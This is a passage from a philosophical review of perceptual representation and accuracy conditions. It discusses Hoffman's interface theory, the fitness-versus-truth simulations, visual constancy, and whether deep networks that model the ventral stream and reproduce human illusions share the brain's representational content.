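Burge names Akins as a major influence on his book. He can accept her view of the temperature sense by saying that it registers information without representing anything, but he needs vision to represent. Springle doubts that the success of Marr's theory or of Bayesian models can establish that it does, since both start from the assumption that vision's job is to describe the scene. *Active vision*, a successful approach in computer vision that has also guided research on animals, starts instead from particular actions and builds systems to perform them. One such system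 turns a surveillance camera to follow a suspect without identifying what it is following. If the suspect drifts 3 degrees to the left of the picture's centre, the camera can turn 3 degrees to the left, and nothing in the system has to describe a person or a distance.

As Springle notes, the two aims need not conflict, because vision could guide action by being accurate. The camera resembles Marr's housefly, and Marr never thought that human vision worked that way. Active vision is a good reason not to take accuracy for granted. To replace accuracy in Burge's argument, though, a rival programme would need an action-based explanation of the same facts, such as why a faint, narrow rhombus seems to move diagonally.

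### Percepts tuned to payoffs

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that natural selection works against accurate perception. His *interface theory* compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored in different places on the disk, and the desktop is useful partly because it hides this. Hoffman holds that even space and time may be features of our interface and not of the world.

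His case rests largely on simulations of evolution. As *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes them, a resource comes in 11 quantities, which might be worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 points. (Water and salt follow this pattern, since both too little and too much can kill.) Each simulated animal's genes determine whether it sees each quantity as red or green. Animals that collect more points leave more offspring, and mutations occasionally change one of the colours.

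A percept counts as accurate, or "veridical", if it preserves order, so that every red quantity is smaller than every green one or the other way round. Two ways of assigning the colours show why accuracy loses:

| | Red | Green | Average payoff of red | Average payoff of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves order | 1 to 5 | 6 to 11 | 9.2 | 11 |
| Tuned to payoff | 1 to 3 and 9 to 11 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 17.6 |

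An animal of the second kind gains far more by choosing green, and in the simulations its descendants take over.

The result depends on the shortage of colours. The order-preserving animals lose because they draw their only distinction in the wrong place. With 11 colours, an animal could respond to each quantity separately and do as well as any rival. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general principle with a world of four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the task is to name the first digit, a percept that separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 always allows a correct answer. A percept that merges only 00 with 10 carries more information, 1.5 bits instead of 1, but allows only 75% correct answers. Adding distinctions to a percept never lowers the best payoff it allows, unless making them reduces the payoff, because the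 animal can ignore them.

### What the theorem compares

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a team that includes Hoffman, also offer a mathematical proof. Their example has three foods and two signals, here called A and B:

| Food | Prior | Probability of A | Probability of B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
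| 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

With the "truth" strategy, the animal estimates which food most probably caused each signal. This is food 2 for A and food 3 for B, and food 2 has the higher payoff, so the animal chooses A. With the "fitness-only" strategy, the animal averages the payoffs of all three foods, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The average is 5 for A and 6.6 for B, so the animal chooses B. The fitness-only strategy does better because it takes into account the one in five chance that B came from the food with a payoff of 20, and the truth strategy does not.

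According to the theorem, if an animal has n possible sensory states, the fitness-only strategy will drive out the truth strategy with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is 0.5 for 5 states and 0.98 for 101. The probability is taken over all possible priors and payoffs, including payoffs that differ wildly between almost identical states of the world. The proof also treats the two strategies' first choices as independent, although both depend on the same priors and payoffs. If each sensory state had only one possible cause, the strategies would always agree.

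Even if we accept these assumptions, the theorem is a weak objection to representation, because *both* strategies assign probabilities to states of the world. In Rescorla's terms, the fitness-only animal has credal states about foods, and it wins because it uses all of them when it chooses. Bayesian modellers already allow for this when they separate the posterior from the loss function.

Prakash and colleagues say they gave both strategies this form so that they could compete on equal terms, and that real perceptual inference is not about the objective world. An animal could store just the two averages, 5 and 6.6, without the probabilities. But suppose it has eaten so much of food 1 that more would be worthless. The averages become about 3.5 for A and 2.6 for B, so A is now the better choice. An animal that stored the probabilities can work this out, but one that stored only the averages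 has to learn new ones.

### One percept for many goals

Berke and colleagues base their reply on changing goals. They imagine frogs whose eggs need moderately salty water but whose best food lives in fresh water. A frog that sees only whether a pool is good for eggs cannot tell a very fresh pool from a very salty one, since both are bad for eggs, and will look for food in the wrong places. A similar problem arises even with a single goal. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, cites the psychologist Anderson's point that an animal trying to keep its salt level steady needs to know whether to take in more salt or less, not just that the level is bad.

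Berke and colleagues changed the simulations so that payoffs varied from round to round. The animals always knew the current payoffs and could adjust their choices to them, but they could not change which quantities looked red. Each simulation started with 1,000 animals and ran for 1,500 generations. With one payoff function, order-preserving percepts came to dominate in only 8% of simulations. That share rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The variety of payoff functions matters more than their number. In separate simulations with two functions, order-preserving percepts always won if the functions hardly overlapped, and won 91% of the time if they overlapped by about half.

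Dalla Riva proves a more general version. Take two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, and let f be the payoff in a given task. The cost of giving both states the same percept depends on

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average over tasks of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

In the simulation, quantities 2 and 10 both earn 2 points, so for that one task σ² is 0 and the animal loses nothing by merging them. If half of the animal's tasks instead award one point per unit, σ² is half of 8², or 32, and an animal that merges the two will do worse. With enough percepts available, the best fixed percept keeps exactly the distinctions that matter to some task. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, reach a related conclusion about changing environments, where information that seems useless now can become useful later.

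All this assumes that goals do not change how things look. If they did, a frog could have one interface for laying eggs and another for feeding. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about this, but point out that one well-known effect, in which a heavy backpack seemed to make hills look steeper, disappeared when experimenters gave people another reason for wearing the backpack. They also accept that the interface theory may be right about animals with very few goals, such as dung beetles.

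The simulations are weaker evidence about accuracy conditions than either side suggests. No simulated animal misperceives, because a quantity of 5 always looks the same to it. "Veridical" describes how the colours divide up the quantities, not whether a particular percept is right. Berke and colleagues therefore give good reason to expect human vision to preserve the order of sizes and distances, but not to think that its states can be wrong. Percepts tuned to payoffs could also have accuracy conditions. If a frog sees pools only as good or bad for eggs, and a polluted pool looks good, the frog has arguably got the pool wrong. Hoffman's argument bears mostly on *which* properties percepts represent.

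### Appropriate instead of accurate

Springle proposes a different standard for such a frog. On her view, perceptual states are more like instructions than descriptions. An instruction is *appropriate* if carrying it out in the present situation would satisfy the need that the action serves. So an instruction to snap is appropriate if snapping would get the frog food. If the insect is poisonous, snapping would be inappropriate even if the frog saw its size and distance perfectly. Peacocke's prey animal is the opposite case, since it gets the distance wrong but is right to run.

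Her proposal has some support in the science. She cites the philosopher Karen Neander, who found that scientists studying the brains and behaviour of frogs and toads rarely talk about errors in what a state represents, but do talk about whether a response is appropriate. If a state leads to one response and serves one need, an explanation may require only the notion of an appropriate response.

Springle's account is harder to apply to a percept that serves many needs. Berke and colleagues note that a tree branch can be used as a weapon, a walking stick, an oar, a splint or a replacement desk leg. Someone who sees the branch as a metre shorter than it is will choose badly in several of these activities, including some that neither they nor their ancestors have ever tried. Springle then faces much the same difficulty as Egan does with a speed estimate that guides several responses, because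 a single error about length would explain why so many instructions are inappropriate at once.

### How well constancy matches the world

Springle also challenges Burge's evidence, arguing that if the constancies show that vision has the function of getting physical sizes and shapes right, vision should be reasonably good at it. She draws on the philosopher Gary Hatfield, who doubts that vision is even meant to present physical size and shape as they are.

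Part of the evidence is that people's answers depend on what the experimenter asks. V. R. Carlson's 1977 review of the research distinguished three kinds of instruction. Suppose the 2.1 cm disc is again moved to twice its original distance. People asked about its projected size give answers close to that size, perhaps about 1.1 cm. Asked how big the disc *looks*, they might say 1.9 cm, which is under-constancy, or sometimes 2.1 cm. Asked how big it *really is*, they say 2.1 cm or slightly more. Earlier experimenters often did not make clear which question they were asking.

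Hatfield also points out that full constancy would look strange, because the walls of a long corridor would not seem to converge. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that the cords looked parallel, and they set them further apart at the far end. Hatfield concludes that the whole of visual space contracts with distance, and that people use concepts and reasoning to judge real sizes. A 2004 study by Carl Granrud supports him. Beyond about 3 metres, things looked smaller with distance to both adults and children. Adults could correct for this when asked about real size, but children who did not yet understand how distance affects appearance gave the same answers whether they were asked about apparent size or real size.

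If Hatfield is right, some of what psychologists have called size constancy comes from judgement, and Burge loses part of his evidence. But bias alone does not show that vision has a function other than accuracy. The slow-speed prior makes speed estimates too slow on average but reduces the typical error. Anyone who wants to explain the contraction of visual space the same way should derive its amount from how unreliable our distance signals are.

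Alternatively, vision may not attribute physical size, in which case parallel cords can look convergent without anyone being mistaken. We would then need to know which property the percept has to match instead. There may be no single answer, since the psychologist Mark Wagner found that no one geometry fits all of people's visual judgements and that different tasks may bring out different geometries. If they do, it would also be harder to argue, against Egan, that several responses draw on one shared estimate.

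### The tilted coin

A similar dispute concerns shape. When a round coin tilts 60 degrees away from the viewer, its image is an ellipse half as high as it is wide. Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people perceive this *perspectival shape* as well as the coin's real one. Their participants took longer to find an oval coin when the other coins were round but tilted, even though they knew the other coins' real shape. Johannes Burge and Tyler Burge replied in 2022 that the experiments do not support this conclusion. On their view, people see the coin's shape and its slant relative to the viewer, and the ellipse is only a feature of the image.

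Slower search shows that the visual system treats tilted round coins and oval coins as similar in some way, but the similarity could arise at a stage of processing that does not represent shape. The two views also imply different accuracy conditions. For Burge and Burge, the percept is accurate if the coin is round and tilts by 60 degrees. If Morales and colleagues are right, the percept must also match the ellipse that the coin presents from the viewer's position.

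The extra condition would be redundant if the perceived ellipse always followed from the perceived shape and slant. Suppose a viewer sees the coin as round but slanted by only 50 degrees. A round coin at that slant would project an ellipse about 0.64 times as high as it is wide. If the viewer also judges the ellipse to be close to 0.64, the error about slant explains the error about the ellipse. If the viewer's judgements stay close to the correct ratio of 0.5, the visual system seems to have a separate estimate of perspectival shape, which can be right when the estimate of slant is wrong.

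## Do deep networks that model the ventral visual stream inherit its representational description?

Weiss and colleagues wrote their model of motion perception as equations, so anyone can look up which quantity in it is an estimate of speed. The models that best predict the activity of neurons in the brain's visual areas are artificial neural networks that researchers train on a task such as recognising objects. Nobody decides in advance what the units inside these networks will respond to, so there is no similar record of what, if anything, each unit estimates.

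Most of this research concerns the *ventral stream*, a series of visual areas that supports object recognition in monkeys and people. It starts with area V1 at the back of the brain, continues through V2 and V4, and ends in inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Neuroscientists routinely say that cells in V1 represent edges and that cells in IT represent things like faces. If a network's units match those cells, one might conclude that the units represent edges and faces too. But one could also argue that if a network that works by arithmetic alone predicts the neurons so well, we may not need to say that the neurons represent anything.

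### Building a network and scoring it

Anyone who builds such a model must choose an architecture, a task, a set of images and a learning rule. The architecture is the number of units and how they connect. In a convolutional network, the kind that started this line of research, each unit multiplies the values in a small patch of the layer below by a set of weights, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is high enough. The same weights apply at every position in the image. Marr and Hildreth's edge filter works in much the same way, except that they derived its weights mathematically, while a network learns its own.

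Training uses no brain data. A typical task is to name the object in each photograph in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. A typical learning rule calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would improve or worsen the network's answers, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that helps. After many rounds, the weights are held fixed.

To test the network, researchers show it the same images as an animal with electrodes in its visual cortex. They then look for a weighted sum of the network's units that reproduces what each electrode recorded:

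predicted response = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

u₁ to uₙ are the activities of the units in one layer, and researchers choose b and the w's separately for each recording site. With enough units, some weighted sum will fit almost any set of responses, so researchers judge the fit only by its predictions for new images. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) chooses the weights on 90% of the images and predicts the responses to the other 10%, repeating this ten times. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) also reduces each layer to 25 combined quantities before fitting.

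The score depends on the correlation, r, between predicted and recorded responses. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. But a neuron's response varies even when the same image comes back, and no model could predict that variation. Researchers therefore divide by a *noise ceiling*, c, which is the correlation between one half of the recorded trials and the other half:

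score = (median of r over all recording sites) / c

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives a ceiling of 0.82 for a standard set of recordings from 168 sites in IT, so a network with a median correlation of 0.41 would have a corrected correlation of 0.5. Some studies instead report the share of explainable variance, which is roughly the square of the corrected correlation. A corrected correlation of 0.7 therefore corresponds to about half of the explainable variance.

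Yamins, Hong and colleagues established the method in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They recorded from two macaques that held their gaze still while pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. The pictures showed objects from eight categories, such as chairs, faces and boats, in many sizes and positions and against unrelated backgrounds. Among nearly 6,000 small networks, those better at telling the categories apart also better predicted neural responses in IT. The correlation was 0.55 for networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 for those the researchers had tuned for recognition.

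They then built a larger network and tuned it on objects not used in the test until it recognised the test objects about as well as people do. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4. Later work found a similar order lower in the visual stream. For example, *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena et al., 2019) found that the fifth of one network's 16 layers predicted V1 best.

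Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical model given the category of every object. It predicted IT responses less well than the network did, and it predicted essentially nothing about V4. Category information alone is therefore not enough to predict the neurons' responses.

### Better networks, but not better models of the brain

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that progress in computer vision no longer produces better models of the brain, although in 2014 it looked as if it would keep doing so. They used Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict neural responses and behaviour, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018. Fit to inferior temporal cortex (IT) rose with accuracy on ImageNet until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point the best networks explained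 about half of the neural variance, much as in 2014, and more accurate networks have done worse. The same reversal appeared in a separate set of recordings, where a network from 2023 that recognises objects better than people do fitted IT no better than one from 2019.

The networks in such rankings differ in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 of their own under controlled conditions. As computing power grew, the average neural score levelled off near 0.48 rather than declining. The match between the networks' confusions and those of primates kept improving, and the curve that Gokce and Schrimpf fitted to it approaches a perfect score. But if the curve is right, halving the remaining mismatch takes about 100,000 times as much computing power.

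The scores are also weaker evidence than they seem about which networks resemble the brain. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched three-second video clips. Networks that had learned from unlabelled video scored highest, but others that had learned to match pictures with text, or to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene, did about as well. In almost every visual area, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did.

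Höfling and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. Activity in V4, for example, predicts activity in some visual areas well and in others badly, and they found that such profiles of predictive accuracy are very stable from person to person. A layer that works like V4 should have a similar profile, but layers in even top-ranked networks often don't.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* gives another reason for caution. Changing a single network's weights in ways that preserve its function can move its IT score as much as switching to another architecture would. Conversely, Höfling's results show that networks built and trained quite differently can have almost the same score. Höfling and colleagues cite the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, among others, for the more general complaint that researchers infer likeness to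 the brain from correlations and rarely test it causally.

### The right answer for a different reason

Linsley and colleagues suspect that accurate networks have become worse models because they recognise things by different features than people do. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs that seemed important for recognising the object. The researchers then mapped which pixels most influenced each network's answer and compared these maps with people's. The closest network captured about half of the variance in people's maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on background textures or watermarks. Training networks to use the features that people had marked made their decisions more human-like and improved their predictions of IT.

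Metamers offer another way to compare what two systems respond to. They are stimuli that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent (*MAME*), so they show which differences the system discards. If networks discarded the same differences as people, two pictures that are equivalent for a network would look alike to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that networks and people differ in what they discard.

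Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network answers "chair" whenever it detects carpet. In photographs of ordinary rooms, it would often be right and agree with a person. They would disagree only when shown something like a chair in a field or a bare carpet.

### Because the task requires it

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, think that a network that resembles part of the brain can explain why that part works as it does. In their view, neurons in the ventral stream respond as they do because the stream needs such responses to perform its task, and a network that has to perform the same task ends up with similar ones. They compare this to the way fins evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, recommend much the same strategy, looking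 for tasks that make a network's properties mirror ours.

Marr asked "why" questions too, but he had to find the relevant facts about the world himself, such as the one about edges that justifies combining his filters. A network picks up such regularities from its training images, and its builders may never find out which ones it uses. They can say that the task and the images produced its units, but they can't explain how a particular fact about the environment makes the calculation work, as Marr could.

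The explanation is good only if there are few ways to do the task. A great many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to resemble a brain. Far fewer could sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins call this the *contravariance principle*, because the range of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. They also borrow an argument from scientific realism. They think it would be a remarkable coincidence if networks that were never given neural data predicted neural responses without sharing something important with the brain.

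Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have proved a version of the principle. Suppose that two networks solve the same hard task, and that a linear map converts one network's activity into the other's at two neighbouring layers. Since the map can blend units together, the individual units might seem free to differ. But in many networks a unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes on the input when it is positive, so its response has a kink at zero. A linear map of the right kind cannot remove the kink. If the match holds both before and after it, individual units have to correspond, apart from their scale. The theorem gives a minimum for how many do:

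share of units that match ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number whose kinks the task requires the layer to use. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80% of them have a counterpart in the other network. A second theorem says that a linear match at the last layer forces a match at all the earlier ones.

These results apply to minimal networks, which have few spare units. A network whose IT score can change a lot while its function stays the same does not seem minimal. The theorems also assume a linear match, and real networks leave about half of the variance in IT unexplained.

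It is also unclear whether recognising categories is the task that matters. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, found that activity in IT was more categorical than in any of 28 models that had learned without strong supervision, so category labels looked essential. But Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, found that networks trained to estimate a few spatial properties, such as an object's position and pose, fitted the ventral stream about as well as networks trained on hundreds of categories. However, *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports evidence that V4 is specialised towards tasks concerned with meaning.

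Some of the match does not depend on the task. According to Yamins and Nayebi, untrained networks often predict neural responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. The choice of training images matters more clearly, since Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on handwritten digits hardly improved the fit. The evidence supports a looser explanation than Cao and Yamins give, namely that many demanding visual tasks, learned from varied images in a suitable architecture, lead to responses partly like the brain's.

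### Do the units inherit what the neurons represent?

The argument that they do might go like this:

1. Neurons in the ventral stream represent distal properties, such as the shapes and categories of objects.
2. Units in a trained network match those neurons.
3. They match because the network and the brain have to solve the same problem.
4. So the units represent those properties too.

The view that these networks inherit the representational description has some appeal. The task in the 2014 experiment concerned chairs rather than patterns of light, and a network could succeed only by treating many different images of chairs alike, which resembles a perceptual constancy. Cao and Yamins also point out that claims about what a brain area represents are partly claims about its function. If the network's units have the same function as the neurons, it would be odd to say that only the neurons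 represent something.

A model need not share all the properties of what it models. A computer model of a storm simulates wind without producing any. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* notes that people who think networks explain the ventral stream can accept that the explanation is incomplete, as long as some of the network's structure and organisation accurately reflects the real system's. Accuracy conditions might not be among the features the two share. The comparison with storms is imperfect, since a network does sort photographs, whereas a simulated storm does no damage. Still, anyone who thinks the network shares the ventral stream's representational content has to give a reason.

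A high neural score is not much of a reason, because the linear map can do some of the work. The formula that gives the disc's width S from its distance d shows how, because taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log S = log d + log(2·tan(θ/2))

A neuron's firing rate might follow log S, while a network has one unit that follows log d and another that follows the last term, which depends only on the image. The sum of the two units would predict the neuron perfectly, but the researcher's regression computes that sum, and no unit in the network follows the disc's width. The prediction would show that information about width is available in the network, but not that the network has a state that presents the disc as 2.1 cm wide, or as any other width.

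If Yamins and Nayebi's theorems applied here, the neuron would have to match a single unit, and the example could not arise. Even then, the match would be between two patterns of activity, which is not enough to show that either represents anything. The metal strips of two thermostats in the same room also match, but neither represents the temperature by Burge's test.

The recordings could hardly reveal accuracy conditions in any case. The monkeys only had to hold their gaze still, and the neural score doesn't measure what they took each picture to show. The pictures of chairs also really did show chairs, so a state that merely varies with chairs would get the same score as a state that presents something as a chair. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to use pictures that mislead the viewer and check whether the neurons, the network's units and the viewer's behaviour all reflect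 the mistake.

Premise 1 is also ambiguous. A physiologist who says that cells in V1 represent edges may mean only that the cells respond most strongly to edges at certain angles. That description also fits a network's early layers, which respond similarly, but Burge would call such responses information registration. On a more demanding reading, the neurons have accuracy conditions. Evidence for this has to come from explanations of what animals and people perceive, including their errors, and the network has to match those explanations as well as the firing rates.

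Nor does the task settle what a unit represents. The best networks in Höfling's study learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, and their training objective doesn't mention categories of objects. And the network that finds chairs by their carpets passes the category test most of the time. If its units inherit their content from IT, they are about chairs. If we go by what drives them, they are about carpet. (Whether labels can settle such cases is a separate question.)

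Inheritance is more plausible for a network that uses the features people use and makes the mistakes they make. But the argument then rests mostly on the mistakes, and the neural score adds little support.

### If optimisation explains the neurons, who needs content?

Burge and Rescorla both rely on the claim that no theory does as well without accuracy conditions. A critic could now offer trained networks as such a theory. Training them requires only arithmetic. If a network gives the labelled category a probability of p, a standard measure of its error on that image is −ln p, which falls from about 0.36 to 0.05 as p rises from 0.7 to 0.95. The calculation is the same whether the label is "chair" or "17". The final weights and the image then determine what every unit does, and the units predict responses in IT better than a model given the correct category of every object.

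Some of what Cao and Yamins say helps the critic, though they do not draw this conclusion themselves. In their view, saying that V1 represents edges makes V1 intelligible, because we can see how responding to edges would help in recognising objects. A complicated network may have no such tidy description of its parts, but we can still explain the parts by the task that shaped them. If they are right, we can explain a neuron well without saying what it represents. This is close to Egan's view that content is a gloss, which we use where it helps.

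The comparison with the model that knows every category is the weakest part of the critic's case. It shows that IT neurons do not respond to category alone, but someone who thinks these neurons also represent shape, size and position would expect the same result.

The networks and perceptual psychology have mostly explained different things. A neural score measures how well a network predicts the number of spikes at a recording site in a fraction of a second. In Burge and Rescorla's examples, perceptual psychology explains why a disc in a dark room looks too small or why a faint rhombus seems to move diagonally. To rival those explanations, a network has to account for the same facts and do more than predict them. Höfling and colleagues distinguish models that serve as tools for prediction from models that share the brain's computations, and argue that current scores may be enough only for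 the tools.

The history of a system's training also can't replace an account of what the system does on a particular occasion. It may explain why a network has a unit that responds to distance, but not why the network's output was 2.1 cm for this 4.2 cm disc. The weights and the image fully explain that output, so they are the more serious rival to a representational explanation. But a list of millions of multiplications would not show whether a single wrong distance caused the error, as it does for the viewer in the dark room. If the network has a state that plays this role, a description that omits it leaves out something useful for prediction. If it has no such state, the critic is right about that network.

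Explanations that appeal to optimisation may also involve content. Cao and Yamins explain the responses as needed for the task, which is to name objects correctly whatever their size, position or angle. Replacing the label "chair" with "17" would not change the training, but nobody could then say what the pictures marked "17" have in common, or why a monkey's brain should group them in the same way. Facts about objects therefore seem to be part of the explanation, not just of a helpful commentary on it.

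The critic can accept this, because it requires only that the network's final answers be correct. The network has to output "chair" when there is a chair, but it does not follow that a unit in an intermediate layer is ever accurate or inaccurate about anything. For the brain, the equivalent standard would be successful behaviour, which a critic like Springle could call appropriate rather than accurate.

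A close match between a network and the brain would support the claim that the two need the same kind of explanation. If we can explain IT only by citing states that can be wrong about objects, we should expect to need such states to explain a network that works the same way. If the images, weights and training are enough to explain the network, that is some reason to think a similar account could be enough for IT. Both possibilities are compatible with the same neural scores, so we cannot use those scores to decide between them.

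## What does it show when trained networks reproduce human illusions?

A high neural score is poor evidence that a network's states can be wrong about anything. Shared mistakes look like more promising evidence, and there are many examples. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks trained on basic visual tasks respond to brightness and colour illusions much as people do, though not always in the same way. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists later networks that reproduce other effects, such as the hollow-mask illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a face bulging outwards.

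### A still picture that rotates

The Rotating Snakes is a picture of rings made from a repeating sequence of black, blue, white and yellow patches. Most people see the rings turn, although the picture is still. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network called PredNet would reproduce the illusion. PredNet predicts the next frame of a video, and training reduces the difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. The researchers trained it on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. Then they gave it 20 identical copies of the picture and had it predict the frames to follow.

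The rings in the predicted frames turned slightly, in the direction people see. A control picture with the same colours, in which people see no motion, produced almost no rotation. In a version with four rings, the image shifted by an average of 0.08 pixels between frames, compared with 0.01 for the control. All four rings turned at once. Watanabe and colleagues admit that this is unlike human vision, because people don't see a ring turn while they attend to it.

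PredNet's design follows *predictive coding*, the theory that each area of the brain predicts its input and passes on only the errors, so the result seemed to support that theory as an explanation of the illusion. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, repeated the result with a network that Watanabe's group had trained. They also trained ten more networks on the same videos, starting from different random weights. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. None predicted rotation for a grey version of the picture, although people do see it rotate. Ten further networks trained on grey video also failed to predict this rotation.

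The differences between networks are not a strong objection by themselves, since people differ too. In a study of a related illusion, 41% of participants did not consistently see motion in the majority's direction. The grey picture is a stronger objection. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, also offer a simpler explanation, in which the outputs of ordinary motion detectors level off when stimulation is strong. Their model has no adjustable numbers and correctly predicts that the illusion reverses for certain shades of grey.

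It is also unclear what kind of error PredNet makes. It outputs pixels, not speeds or directions. Watanabe and colleagues found the rotation by running a separate program that measures motion between two frames. PredNet's prediction is wrong about the pixels, since the next frame would have been identical to the last, but the claim that it is also wrong about motion would need further argument.

### A slow bias without a slow world

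In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a network called MotionNet to classify the speed and direction of moving images. It has one layer of filters and 64 output units, one for each combination of eight speeds and eight directions. The researchers made 64,000 short sequences by sliding small patches of photographs across a frame, labelled each one with the correct speed and direction, and trained the network on 44,800 of them. It classified about 80% of new sequences correctly, whereas guessing would get 1.6% right.

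After training, MotionNet gave slower speeds for faint gratings than for bold ones. It also gave a diagonal direction for a faint, narrow rhombus but the correct direction for a wide one. Weiss and colleagues had explained these effects with a prior that favours slow speeds. But every speed was equally common in MotionNet's training, so it could not have learned that prior from how often each speed occurred.

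Rideaux and Welchman traced the bias to the network's *offsets*, fixed amounts that each unit adds to its weighted input. Suppose a fast grating at full contrast drives a "fast" unit by 1 and a "slow" unit by 0.5, and the slow unit has an offset of 0.3. The fast unit's response is then 1 and the slow unit's is 0.8. If the contrast falls to 0.4, the fast unit's response falls to 0.4, but the slow unit's falls only to 0.5 (0.2 plus the offset of 0.3), so the slow unit now responds more strongly. The rhombus has a similar explanation. Units tuned to fast speeds signal its true direction, units tuned to slow speeds signal the diagonal, and low contrast gives the slow units more influence.

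Training produced these offsets because neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a patch that moves slowly passes over less variation than a fast one. Across 5,000 sequences, speed and contrast (measured over the whole sequence) had a correlation of 0.19, which is weak but makes low contrast a sign of slow motion.

The two explanations make different predictions, as the table shows. The first three rows concern networks that Rideaux and Welchman trained, and the last two concern people.

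| Change | Prior over speeds predicts | Link between contrast and speed predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speeds equally common in training | No slow bias | Slow bias at low contrast | Slow bias |
| Fast speeds twice as common as slow ones | Fast bias | Slow bias | Slow bias |
| Slow sequences given higher contrast than fast ones | No change | Fast bias at low contrast | Fast bias |
| Speed made to fluctuate, with contrast unchanged | Slower judgements | No change | No reliable change |
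| People see many fast-moving patterns | Weaker slow bias | No change, unless the link changes too | Weaker slow bias, according to Rescorla |

The networks show that a learned link between contrast and speed is enough to produce the bias, but not that people have such a link. To test whether they do, Rideaux and Welchman had eight people compare the speeds of gratings that varied in contrast or in how steadily they moved. Fluctuating speeds made people's judgements less consistent than low contrast did, so a slow-speed prior should have biased those judgements more. But only low contrast reliably made gratings look slower.

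This is good evidence against a prior that takes over whenever people are unsure. It is weaker evidence against the model of Weiss and colleagues, where the prior matters when the *measurements* are noisy, because a viewer might measure each momentary speed well and become unsure only when averaging them. The last row of the table also favours a prior over speeds, so people may well use both kinds of knowledge.

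Rideaux and Welchman allow that their explanation can take a Bayesian form. Suppose that slow and fast motions are equally common, and 60% of slow sequences and 40% of fast ones have low contrast. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability of 0.6 that a low-contrast sequence is slow. The estimate favours slow speeds although the prior does not, because the relevant knowledge is in the likelihood. Rescorla could accept this and revise his account of which credal states people have. But an offset is also a clear example of what Orlandi calls a bias, since it shifts the outcome without standing for anything in particular.

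### Does the second explanation mention inaccuracy?

MotionNet's mechanism predicts that the narrow rhombus will seem to change direction at low contrast. Critics of accuracy conditions could not explain this change by saying that low contrast simply weakens the speed signal. They can now explain it with MotionNet's mechanism, which they can describe as sums of weighted inputs and offsets without calling any state inaccurate.

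It is harder to explain why the network has those offsets without mentioning accuracy. The offsets improved its answers on photographs, where low contrast goes with slow motion, but they cause errors on gratings because an experimenter sets a grating's contrast independently of its speed. This explanation compares the network's answers with the actual speeds, though the critic can reply, as with networks that name objects, that only the final answers need to be right or wrong.

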